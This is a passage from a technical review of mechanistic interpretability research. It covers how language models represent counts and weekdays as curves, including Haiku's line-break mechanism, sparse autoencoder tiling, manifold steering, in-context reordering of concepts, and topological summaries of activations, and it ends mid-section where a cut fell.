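An ordinary linear probe does not reveal this shape. After layer 1, it predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, and a fit this close would also be expected if the counts lay on a straight line. The team also trained a probe with a separate weight vector for each of the 150 counts. Its typical error was 5 characters, and six components accounted for 82% of the variance of the weight vectors.

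Interventions confirmed that the model uses this six-dimensional space. Erasing it in one early layer strongly affected predictions only when the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, the team also replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for other counts, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

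### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be a poor way to represent 150 counts. If neighbouring counts are far enough apart to withstand noise, the largest count needs a vector about 150 times as long as the smallest. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before each module processes them, which removes most of the difference in length between vectors that point in the same direction.

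On a circle, all the vectors have the same length. With 150 counts around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. Ripples increase this distance. Take the rippled curve with three frequencies, shrunk so that its points also have length 1:

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t) / √3

As t increases, the point moves √((1² + 2² + 3²)/3) = 2.16 times as fast as on the plain circle, so neighbouring counts are now 0.090 apart.

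The tradeoff is that some distant counts become more alike. The cosine similarity of two points an angle Δ apart is (cos Δ + cos 2Δ + cos 3Δ)/3. It falls to −0.44 for counts 31 characters apart, then rises to just above zero for counts 53 apart. The team found a similar rebound, which they call ringing, in Haiku's average activations and in the probe's weights.

They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, so ripples are a good way to keep many values distinct in few dimensions. This doesn't prove that Haiku has ripples for that reason, since word statistics can also produce them.

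### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku can infer the line width from earlier lines. At each line break, it uses a second curve to store the length of the line that just ended. Attention heads, the parallel units of an attention module, then compare the two curves. Each head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from every earlier token. It copies most of its information from the tokens whose keys have the largest inner product with the query.

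In the residual stream, the probe vectors for a count and for the equal width are only loosely aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25 at most. Some heads, which the team calls boundary heads, rotate the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. If both curves were plain circles, the inner product would be

cos(θ_width − θ_count − δ)

where δ is the fixed angle of the rotation. It is largest when the width exceeds the count by a certain number of characters, whatever the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. Counts on a straight line would not allow this, because the inner product would be proportional to count × width, which has no peak.

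A single boundary head is not precise enough. For example, one produces nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku has about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs separates all the distances that matter. Two principal components capture 92% of this sum's variance across distances.

Late in the model, the space left on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. The team derived such a boundary from average activations and applied it to real text, where it distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They acknowledge that this account of the mechanism is incomplete because it does not cover words made of several tokens. They also did not work out how the model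 combines the widths of several earlier lines.

Several heads together compute the character count. In the first layer, the output of each important head lies nearly along a ray, but the sum of five of these outputs forms a curve that predicts the count with an R² of 0.93. Using 11 heads from the first two layers raises the R² to 0.97. Roughly, each head estimates the number of tokens since the last line break, multiplies it by an average token length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens.

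These heads find the start of the line by attending to the last line break, so drawing their attention elsewhere should disrupt the count. Some of them also attend to a pair of at-signs, which in listings of code changes can mark a new place to start counting. Inserting the pair into the aluminum example, without making the line longer, disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. The team then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the most likely token. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly code symbols and delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the error follows from it and would be hard to guess otherwise.

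### Counts in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the analysis on 1,000 web documents with lines of 150 characters. GPT-2 models placed 12% to 20% of line breaks correctly, Pythia 410M placed 64%, and the Gemma 2 models placed 71% to 78%. Pythia 410M is smaller than the largest GPT-2, and T-Tech suspects that the training text matters more than model size.

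Models that placed line breaks well generally had a clear curve for the character count. The best probes for the count reached an R² of 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.85 in Qwen3 8B and 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.36 in GPT-2. Gemma 3 4B was an exception. Its best probe reached only 0.49, even though all the Gemma 3 models placed at least 64% of line breaks correctly. The curves were also simpler than Haiku's, with three components holding at least 94% of the variance in every model except GPT-2. Probes read the count best in layers 3 to 18, later than in Haiku.

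In Llama, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, which T-Tech notes is close to the line width. But PCA fits its waves to the range of positions in the data, so smoothness alone could give a similar figure, and the team tested only one width. They also made no interventions and did not look for boundary heads, so the reproduction supports the existence of the curve but not yet the claim about how the model computes with it.

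Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in other ordered quantities. Besides brackets and table rows, they studied table columns, the indentation of Python code, and the number of digits in a number. The columns lay close to a line, and indentation needed two or three dimensions. Digit count needed four or five, and its points were not in order, although a probe could partly read the count.

Their clearest success, bracket depth, is weaker than it looks. One component holds over 90% of the variance in the depth centroids, but it may mainly separate "no brackets" from "some brackets". In the only layer of Gemma 2 2B for which they show the similarities between depths, depth 0 stands apart and depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and one such outlier is enough to put most of the variance on a line. A probe for the exact depth was right 99% of the time on its training data but only 53% to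 57% on new data.

They also checked whether attention heads rearrange these shapes. Their twist score is one minus the correlation between the distances between centroids before and after a head maps them to queries. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3 4B and 0.21 to 0.33 in the two Gemma models. Qwen's high-scoring heads kept the indentation levels in order, as Haiku's heads do with counts. For the number of digits, the highest score was 0.72, but the order was mostly lost. Distortion alone is therefore not evidence that a head computes with a curve.

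### Capture, tiling and dilution

The team that studied Haiku first noticed the count through ten features from a large dictionary, which they had trained similarly to an SAE. Each feature is active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlap and widen as the count grows. The features resemble place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them.

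A dictionary could also represent the curve without dividing it up. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this capture. An SAE captures a shape with precision ε if there is one fixed set S of dictionary directions such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x) Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x of the shape

where the sum runs over the directions Dᵢ in S, and zᵢ(x) is how strongly direction i is active at x. The set may have no more members than the number of dimensions the shape spans, which is two for a circle. When different directions cover different parts of the shape instead, they call it tiling. Tiling has two forms. In shattering, hardly any two parts share active directions. In dilution, the active directions overlap a lot, but no small set of them reproduces the whole shape.

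They prove a theorem on when good reconstruction guarantees capture. The shape must lie in a flat subspace of k dimensions, and k dictionary directions must span exactly that subspace. In addition, the highest cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary, μ, must satisfy

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

The precision is then proportional to the reconstruction error. The limit on μ is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions like Haiku's. Real dictionaries can easily exceed these limits, since the SAE directions linked as neighbours in Mistral's clusters had a similarity of at least 0.5. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that can give directions negative weights, whereas SAEs use only positive ones. Two directions with positive weights cover only the wedge between them, so covering a circle centred on the origin usually takes at least three.

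To see what SAEs do in practice, the team built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of points from four of the shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 directions, of which 3 to 25 could be active at once. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active directions. With fewer, they split shapes across unrelated groups of directions, and with many more, redundant directions diluted the shapes. Four shapes together need about ten directions on average, so even the best SAEs could not capture every shape in a data point exactly. Groups of directions that matched the shapes appeared most clearly with 8 to 16 active.

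Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as years, temperatures, colours and weekdays. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of directions matched the dimensions of a concept's shape. It would have stopped improving at that point if the SAEs had captured the shape, so the result indicates dilution. Some of the features for years responded to the last digit, becoming active once a decade, and others responded to the decade itself.

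### Features spent on a curve

Tiling can take up directions that an SAE could have used for other concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle. The training loss kept falling as they added dozens of directions. When a common concept lies on such a curve, finer tiling may reduce the loss more than learning a new, rare concept.

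They model this as a problem of allocation. Suppose the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and n directions reduce the loss on a concept to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that an SAE with N directions discovers grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for instance, a dictionary 100 times as large finds only 29 times as many concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million directions used so many of them on a single curve that it found only 3 million concepts.

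Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. They also found a reason to doubt it, which is that when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs did not tile the shape, and extra directions soon stopped helping. The weekday feature in GPT-2 also varies in radius, depending on its intensity, but the SAE there had still learned several directions around it.

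### Grouping features by when they are active

If an SAE scatters a curve over many features, researchers have to put the pieces back together. Engels and colleagues grouped directions by cosine similarity, but directions that jointly span a plane can be perpendicular, and those that cover distant parts of a curve may have little in common. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of activity. They set sᵢ to 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not, and fit a model from physics, the Ising model:

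p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures whether two features are active together more or less often than hᵢ, hⱼ and the other features would predict. Capture should give positive couplings, because the same features are active everywhere on the shape. Shattering should give negative couplings, because different features are active on different parts of the shape. Dilution should give a mixture of the two. The method therefore groups features with strong couplings of either sign.

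In the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes. For Llama, the team compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, but cosine similarity did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, did about as well, and nine features are too few to show that the Ising model is worth the added complexity.

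The method also found a shape nobody was looking for, which seems to encode the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The team ran steering experiments on five other concepts but not on this one, so it is unclear whether the model uses this shape. They describe the whole procedure as a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts at once make the groups less distinct.

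### Unstable dictionaries and the discrete view

SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features, which critics take as a sign that the features are not real parts of the model. Bhalla and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation. A circle can be tiled in infinitely many equivalent ways, just as a pie can be cut into eight equal slices starting from any point on its edge. Two SAEs could therefore learn entirely different features that represent the same circle.

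They tested this by comparing SAEs of different designs. Their dictionary directions matched poorly across designs, as did their features' activity on random text. On inputs that varied along one known curve, the patterns of activity matched well. The explanation predicts this result, but so does a simpler one. Any SAE with a low reconstruction error has to preserve most differences between its inputs, and here the inputs differed mainly in one respect. Repeating the comparison on a set of unrelated concepts, which form no curve, would show how much of the agreement comes from the shape. The explanation also covers only features that belong to a curve, and no one has measured what share of a dictionary those features make up.

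Another response is that the discrete features were already an adequate description. In Haiku, the ten count features closely reproduce the curve of 150 averages, with slight kinks near the features. A table of how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature can also describe the boundary heads' rotation. The Anthropic team accepts both descriptions as true and calls them dual, but objects that the discrete one is longer because it replaces a single rotation with a table of interactions. They call this extra length a "complexity tax".

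The team also reports that the discrete description helped in practice, because the features, which an algorithm had found without labels, showed them which quantities to look for. Their earlier attempts at probing and patching had failed. They were training probes for a single direction and did not expect the line width to be stored only at line breaks. They could draw the curve only after they had the features, because drawing it requires knowing the variable and having examples of each value. The curve is also not always the better summary, since the activations for weekdays leave most of their curve empty.

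### Steering along the curve

The two descriptions suggest different ways to change a model's behaviour. Steering usually means adding a fixed vector to the activations, which moves them in a straight line. If a concept lies on a curve, the straight path between two values leaves the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. The team moved activations from one centroid to another in 50 steps, either directly or along a smooth curve through the centroids in between.

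They scored a path by how close its outputs stayed to the curve they had fitted to the model's normal answer probabilities. The distance between an output p and a point q on that curve is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero if the two are identical. The score is the distance from each output to the nearest point on the curve, averaged over the path.

They then ran the test in reverse. They searched for activations that would produce a path along the curve of normal outputs, and checked whether these activations followed the curve of normal activations.

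| Concept | Distance from normal outputs, curved path | Distance from normal outputs, straight path | Fit of the activations found in reverse to the curve (R²) | Fit of a straight path to the curve (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the outputs along the curved path were 2.8 times closer to normal ones. The reverse test is more informative because the search did not use the fitted curve of activations, though it did run in a space of principal components from the same data.

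The setup of the forward comparison favours the curve. A curved path from Tuesday to Friday passes through the centroids for Wednesday and Thursday, where the output is bound to be normal. A fairer comparison would use a path that joins the same centroids with straight segments. Bhalla and colleagues steered along straight segments between consecutive averages for temperatures, ages, years, colours and days, and also saw the output change smoothly. Passing through the values in order may therefore matter more than following a curve between them.

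The score also counts every departure from the curve as unnatural, but some are normal, such as the shift towards the middle of the weekday ring when the day is uncertain. In a second case, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026, *The Shape of Beliefs*) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random whole numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. Its activations formed one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another as the standard deviation varied.

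Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 moved the predicted mean to 500 but made the spread far too wide. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the real data from a mean of 300 to 700 partway through the list, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread first widened and took about 300 numbers to recover. The model's own predictions therefore passed through wide distributions, as they did with straight-line steering. Which route is better depends on whether the aim is a narrow or a wide distribution around an intermediate value.

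Steering on a fitted surface also works in two dimensions. When a prompt assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, moving along one axis of the surface changed the row in the model's answers and mostly left the column unchanged. Another test used a small network that predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along a straight path produced blurred or ambiguous cars halfway, while steering along the curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill. These images are better evidence than the distances here, because the team computed the car's "output probabilities" from distances between activations, so the activation and output curves were certain to resemble each other.

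### Benchmarks for concepts with many values

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of finding a concept's representation, using six concepts with many values (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) and four models. Each method produces a direction, a flat subspace, a curve or some other region. The benchmark draws random points from that region, blends them into the activations while the model answers unrelated questions, and has another language model judge the answers. The score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of four ratings: whether the answer mentions the concept, whether it is fluent, whether it follows the instruction, and how many of the concept's values appear across answers.

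The curve-fitting method needs values in a known order, and the benchmark scores it only on weekdays:

| Method, scored on weekdays | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days missing | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Best flat subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
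| SAE features | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Best single direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.73 |

The curve clearly outperforms flat subspaces only in Gemma, and only with all seven days. Its small advantage makes sense because the weekday circle lies in a plane where, at least in Mistral, even points well off the circle still correspond to a day. Concepts whose curves bend through many dimensions, such as years, would better test whether curvature matters.

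The low scores for SAE features bear on a second claim by Bhalla and colleagues, that steering with a single feature works poorly because it pushes activations off a curve. Appapogu and colleagues used groups of up to 16 features, which also did poorly, even for concepts such as animals that have no known curve. Much of the gap between SAE features and flat subspaces seems to come from the starting point. The flat subspaces were centred on the concept's average activation, while the SAE directions started from zero, and the other methods also scored much worse when centred on zero. In Gemma 3 1B, random points around the average, with no learned directions, scored 1.39 across the six concepts, compared with 0.99 for SAE features and 1.59 for the best flat subspace. Testing an SAE group centred on the concept's average would show how much of the remaining weakness is due to curvature.

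## Whether the shape is stored or built from the prompt

Most of the curves and circles reported so far come from prompts in which words keep their usual meaning and order. Such prompts can't distinguish between two explanations of the weekday circle. The model may have learned a fixed map of the week in training and reuse it whenever a weekday comes up, or it may arrange the days afresh for each prompt, with the calendar order appearing because nothing in the prompt contradicts it. The weekday ring keeps its orientation across the web excerpts that Gupta and colleagues collected, but few of those excerpts are likely to put the days in a different order. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to test the model on prompts that reorder the days.

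### Learning a new order from examples

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a grid or a ring. They gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences of neighbouring words, and the model had to continue with a valid neighbour. They averaged the model's recent activations for each word. As the sequence got longer, these averages came to form the grid or ring in the first two principal components.

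The result was different for weekdays. The team placed the seven days in a shuffled order on a new ring and showed the model random pairs of neighbours. At layer 21, the first two components still showed the calendar ring, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Even so, the model's answers followed the new ring once it had seen enough examples.

The new ring's position should be interpreted with some caution. If the calendar circle has a second harmonic, a wave with two cycles per week, that wave could also occupy the third and fourth components, where it would place days three apart next to each other. A new ring linking days three apart could therefore appear there without any examples. However, Park and colleagues found that new neighbours moved closer together along these components as the examples accumulated, which a fixed harmonic would not explain.

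The shape could also be a by-product of copying. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, points to attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. They rely on other heads, called previous-token heads, that add information about the preceding word to the current one. In a walk on a grid the preceding word is always a neighbour, so each word's average contains some of its neighbours' vectors. Arditi took 16 random vectors, added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and obtained a grid in the PCA plot. On a ring of seven, the same step multiplies the wave with k cycles by

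1 + cos(2πk/7)

which is 1.62, 0.78 and 0.10 for k = 1, 2 and 3. Random vectors start with equal variance in all three waves, so after a single step the ring holds 81% of the variance.

Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads in Llama destroyed the grid and cut accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.3. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads, which do the predicting, cut accuracy to about 0.4 but left the grid intact, so a clear grid is not enough for the model to do the task well. Arditi concedes that mixing alone should produce the grid early in the sequence, but it appears late.

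Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, think copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and the average activations showed both shapes, in perpendicular planes. They also took the average difference between activations in grid and ring prompts, multiplied it by five, and added it to activations in new ring prompts. This moved the model's preferences 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

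### Stating a new order as a rule

In *Context Is King*, Elad David and Max Fomin of the company Zenity gave the model no examples. They told it that the calendar had been redefined, listed the only valid order of the days (Wednesday, Monday and so on), and asked which day comes a certain number of steps after another. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers, and averaged it over 36 versions of the question for each day.

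To compare these averages with an order, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain, RSA describes a representation by a table of the dissimilarities between all pairs of items, then correlates it with the table that a hypothesis predicts. For weekdays i and j, the measured dissimilarity is

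Dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(cᵢ − c̄, cⱼ − c̄)

where cᵢ is the centroid for day i and c̄ is the mean of the centroids. If the days form a ring of N items, the prediction is the number of steps between them:

Tᵢⱼ = min(|i − j|, N − |i − j|).

The score is the Spearman rank correlation between D and T over all pairs. It uses only the order of the dissimilarities, so they need not be proportional to the number of steps. Of the 21 pairs of days, seven are one step apart, seven are two apart and seven are three apart. Measured dissimilarities rarely tie exactly, so the highest score a real ring of days can reach is about 0.94.

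Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's tau-a over Spearman's rank correlation when some hypotheses predict many ties, because Spearman's can favour those hypotheses over more detailed ones. This bias doesn't affect a comparison between two orders on a ring, which predict the same number of ties, but it could favour a ring over a line, which predicts fewer.

The table gives average scores over ten random orders, for the order in the prompt and for the calendar.

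| Model | Days, order in prompt | Months, order in prompt | Days, calendar | Months, calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | +0.81 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | +0.54 | −0.03 | +0.14 |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.72 | +0.58 | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | +0.59 | −0.06 | +0.23 |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | +0.71 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.44 | +0.19 |
| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.46 | +0.24 | +0.38 |

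When the prompt gave Gemma-31B the normal week instead, the calendar order scored +0.87 and the scrambled order −0.10, so the shape followed the rule in the prompt. Of the smaller models, only Qwen-9B clearly kept the old ring for days, though it switched to the new order for months. Llama 3.1 8B scored just 0.08 for the new order of days. Size alone doesn't explain these differences, since even the smallest Gemma switched.

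The old ring may still be present when the calendar score is near zero. RSA mostly reflects the directions in which the centroids vary most, and an average over ten random orders scatters by roughly 0.08 even when no trace of the calendar remains, so an old ring with a tenth of the new one's variance could go unnoticed. Asking about steps does not fully explain the new ring, because the new order still outscored the calendar by 0.52 in Gemma-31B and 0.41 in Qwen-27B when the prompt only mentioned a day.

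### The same days as a ring, a line or a tree

David and Fomin also changed how the days were related. One rule arranged them in a cycle, another in an open line, and a third in a binary tree, in which each parent has two children. For the tree, the score measures how well dissimilarity tracks the difference in depth (the number of levels below the top). The table also gives the effective dimension, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the principal components. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 2 if two directions share it equally.

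| Rule | Score, Gemma-31B | Effective dimension, Gemma-31B | Score, Qwen-27B | Effective dimension, Qwen-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, scored as a ring | +0.72 | 4.0 | +0.71 | 3.8 |
| Line, scored as a ring | +0.39 | 1.5 | +0.65 | 2.7 |
| Tree, scored by depth | +0.67 | 1.8 | +0.68 | 2.1 |

The tree result is the strongest evidence against a fixed map at the end of the prompt, because reordering a stored ring would not turn it into a tree. But the shape only partly matches a tree. In larger trees made of unrelated nouns, items at the same depth lay close together, while parents and children, which are neighbours in a tree, were the farthest apart. The model seems to represent levels much better than branches. Shuffling the rule's lines to separate siblings barely changed Gemma-31B's depth score (0.83 before, 0.82 after). However, parents still occurred more often in the rule than childless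 items, which could account for some of the layering.

Persistent homology gave a similar result. When the rule arranged unrelated nouns in a cycle, the most persistent loop lasted 11.5 times as long as in random points for Gemma-31B and 8.4 times as long for Gemma-E2B. For the tree, which has no loop, the ratio was still 2.0 in Gemma-31B and 4.7 in Qwen-27B, so exceeding the random baseline is not enough to show a cycle. That baseline is low because random points are nearly equidistant in many dimensions and form only short loops. David and Fomin had to use random points because shuffling labels leaves a barcode unchanged. They treat the result only as confirmation, because 7 to 12 points produce very few bars. The test also provides little evidence about weekdays in particular, since the cycle consisted of unrelated nouns.

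Their main evidence for a closed ring is the closure ratio, which is lower when the curve is closer to closing. In Gemma-31B, the ratio was 2.09 for a plain list of days and 1.09 when the prompt also stated that the last day leads back to the first, with the two names side by side. When the prompt named the two days together without relating them, the curve stayed open, with a ratio of 2.19. When it stated the relation by list position instead, the ratio was 1.47. So the relation matters in Gemma, and putting the names together strengthens its effect. In Qwen-27B, only stating the relation with the names side by side made much difference, lowering the ratio from 1.96 for the plain list to 1.36. These figures come from only three orders of the days.

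### Swapping one day for another

To test whether the model uses the new order, David and Fomin patched activations. In a question about one day, they replaced the activation at that day's token with another day's activation under the same rule. They did this for all 42 ordered pairs of days in each of two scrambled orders. Gemma-31B always answered with the day that follows the inserted day in the scrambled order. Under the normal order, the same swap always produced the calendar day after the inserted day. Inserting a random vector of the same length produced the expected answer only 14% of the time, which is the chance rate for seven days.

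The control shows that the content of the inserted activation matters, and the reversal between the two prompts shows that the model follows whichever order the prompt gives. Neither result shows that the model uses the ring at the last token, because the swap supplies the day the question is about, and the model could then find that day in the list and copy the next one. David and Fomin accept that they have not identified a geometric direction that carries the effect.

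The models' mistakes also fit reading from a list better than rotating a point around a ring. If a model used rotation, six steps should be no harder than one. Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B answered every one-step question correctly, but averaged only 57% and 44% across questions of one to six steps. When told to work through the order one step at a time, they reached 100% and 99%.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) found that a model's activation at the last token of a prompt can encode a position in a list. Zhou gave models facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", and measured how this activation changed when the question switched from the first fact to the second. Adding the average change to the activation for questions about new people and foods made Qwen2.5 7B answer with the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 36%. Adding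 random vectors almost never worked.

If a list of redefined weekdays works the same way, the points at the end of the prompt represent "first item", "second item" and so on. The model would have learned these positions in training, and the prompt would only assign a day to each, so the shape would be partly stored and partly built. This would explain why a plain list gives an open curve, but not why the curve closes when the prompt states that the order repeats. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the third item has nearly the same centroid under every scrambled order. David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds a new shape or rearranges a stored one.

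### Why the two studies disagree

Park and colleagues read activations at the tokens for the days, whereas David and Fomin read them at the end of the prompt. When David and Fomin followed the activations through the question in Gemma-31B, they found the calendar order at the day's token and the new order by the end of the sentence. The rule comes before the question, so the model had already processed it when it reached the day. The activation at the day's token seems mainly to identify the day, and the prompt's order replaces the calendar order later.

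In the experiment with examples, these two places are the same, because the model predicts the next day at the current day's token. The same activation therefore has to identify the current day and help select its neighbour. This may be why both rings appeared there, the old one in the leading components and the new one in later components.

How the prompt presents the structure also matters. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave four open models walks on a grid, followed by examples of a rule such as "move two steps down". The activations reflected the grid, but the models applied the rule correctly at most about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%. Examples can therefore produce the right shape without making it very useful for a new task, and a stated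 rule may well reshape the activations more thoroughly.

The studies also used different models, which prevents a firm conclusion about the other two differences. The old ring remained dominant in Llama 3.1 8B, and an instruction-tuned version of that model also failed to form the new ring from a stated rule. Neither study shows one model keeping the old ring after examples and dropping it after a rule. Giving Gemma-31B the examples and measuring its representations at both places would help separate the explanations.

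### What it means for a model to have a circle

A claim that a model has a circle of weekdays has to specify the token, the layer and the kind of prompt. In Gemma-31B, the days can lie in calendar order at one token and, a few tokens later, in a scrambled order or in the levels of a tree. The calendar circle at the day's token is more likely to be stored, since word statistics explain it and it persists when the prompt gives a rule that contradicts it. The shape at the end of the prompt depends on the instructions, so a curve fitted there on ordinary prompts may put the days in the wrong order for another prompt.

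Engels and colleagues changed the day in Mistral and Llama 3 by moving it around the circle, which still shows that the circle identifies the day under ordinary prompts. Repeating these edits under a redefined calendar would test whether the circle does anything more. If it only identifies the day, moving Monday to Thursday should make the model answer with whatever follows Thursday in the new order. The whole-activation swaps gave that result, but they also replaced everything else at the token.

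## The topology of whole activation clouds

For weekdays, researchers know which point belongs to which day, what order to expect, and what to edit to test whether the model uses the ring. Other studies give up these advantages to describe all of a layer's activations at once, whatever the inputs are about. They usually summarize each layer with a few numbers, such as Betti numbers or the average length of the bars, so researchers can compare layers, networks or stages of training without first choosing a concept.

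Such numbers are harder to interpret than a ring of weekdays. If the activations for 500 unrelated prompts form a loop, its bar doesn't show which prompts lie on the loop or what they have in common, so there is no obvious edit to try. Athreya and Rosen (*HOLE*, 2025) note that numerical summaries of a barcode discard the link between a topological feature and the labelled points behind it. Their visualisation tool keeps the labels but tracks only separate pieces, because they want to see where a classifier separates its classes, and a loop within one class would not help with that.

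Topological summaries can also change for reasons that have little to do with shape. The bars in a persistence barcode get longer when activations have larger norms, and random points in many dimensions form short-lived loops. A topological summary is therefore worth computing only if it predicts something that the points' spread, pairwise distances and density do not.

### Nine disks in ten layers

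The idea that deep networks work by simplifying topology comes mainly from Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*. They built three data sets with known Betti numbers, each with two entangled classes. In the first, one class filled nine separate disks and the other filled the area around them, a single piece with nine holes. The second had nine pairs of interlocked rings, and the third had nine sets of nested spheres. They trained at least 30 networks of each design until the networks made no errors on the training data and almost none on new data. Then they computed the Betti numbers of one class at every layer.

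Each layer stretches some parts of the data and squeezes others, so distances are not comparable between layers. Naitzat and colleagues therefore linked each point to its k nearest neighbours and measured distance by the number of links between two points. For the disks, k was 14 and the scale was 2.5, so two points counted as connected if they were at most two links apart. They chose values that gave the correct Betti numbers for the input and kept them for all layers.

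In the ten-layer networks, the nine pieces merged into one on the way to the output, and most of the loops and voids in the other data sets disappeared. This happened fastest with ReLU, more slowly with leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative values by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero), and slowest with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Naitzat and colleagues suggest that this speed is a reason why ReLU networks perform better. ReLU can change topology because it can send different points to the same place. Tanh is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse, which cannot change topology, so they attribute the changes in tanh networks to rounding errors.

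Leaky ReLU is a problem for this explanation because it is also a homeomorphism but simplified the data faster than tanh. The linear part of a layer could merge points instead, but a 15-by-15 matrix almost always has an inverse. In the leaky ReLU networks with 15 neurons in every hidden layer, the true Betti numbers should therefore have stayed the same until the final layer, which has two neurons. The measured Betti numbers fell earlier, so they must partly reflect points moving closer together without merging.

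Real data add another difficulty, since nobody knows their true Betti numbers and so nobody knows which scale is correct. For images of handwritten zeros, Naitzat and colleagues added up the numbers of pieces, loops and voids at three scales:

| Activation function | Scale | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
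| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 9 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The total falls sharply at the smallest scale, but at the largest scale there is nothing to simplify, and the tanh network ends with a higher total than it started with.

### Merged, or only close together

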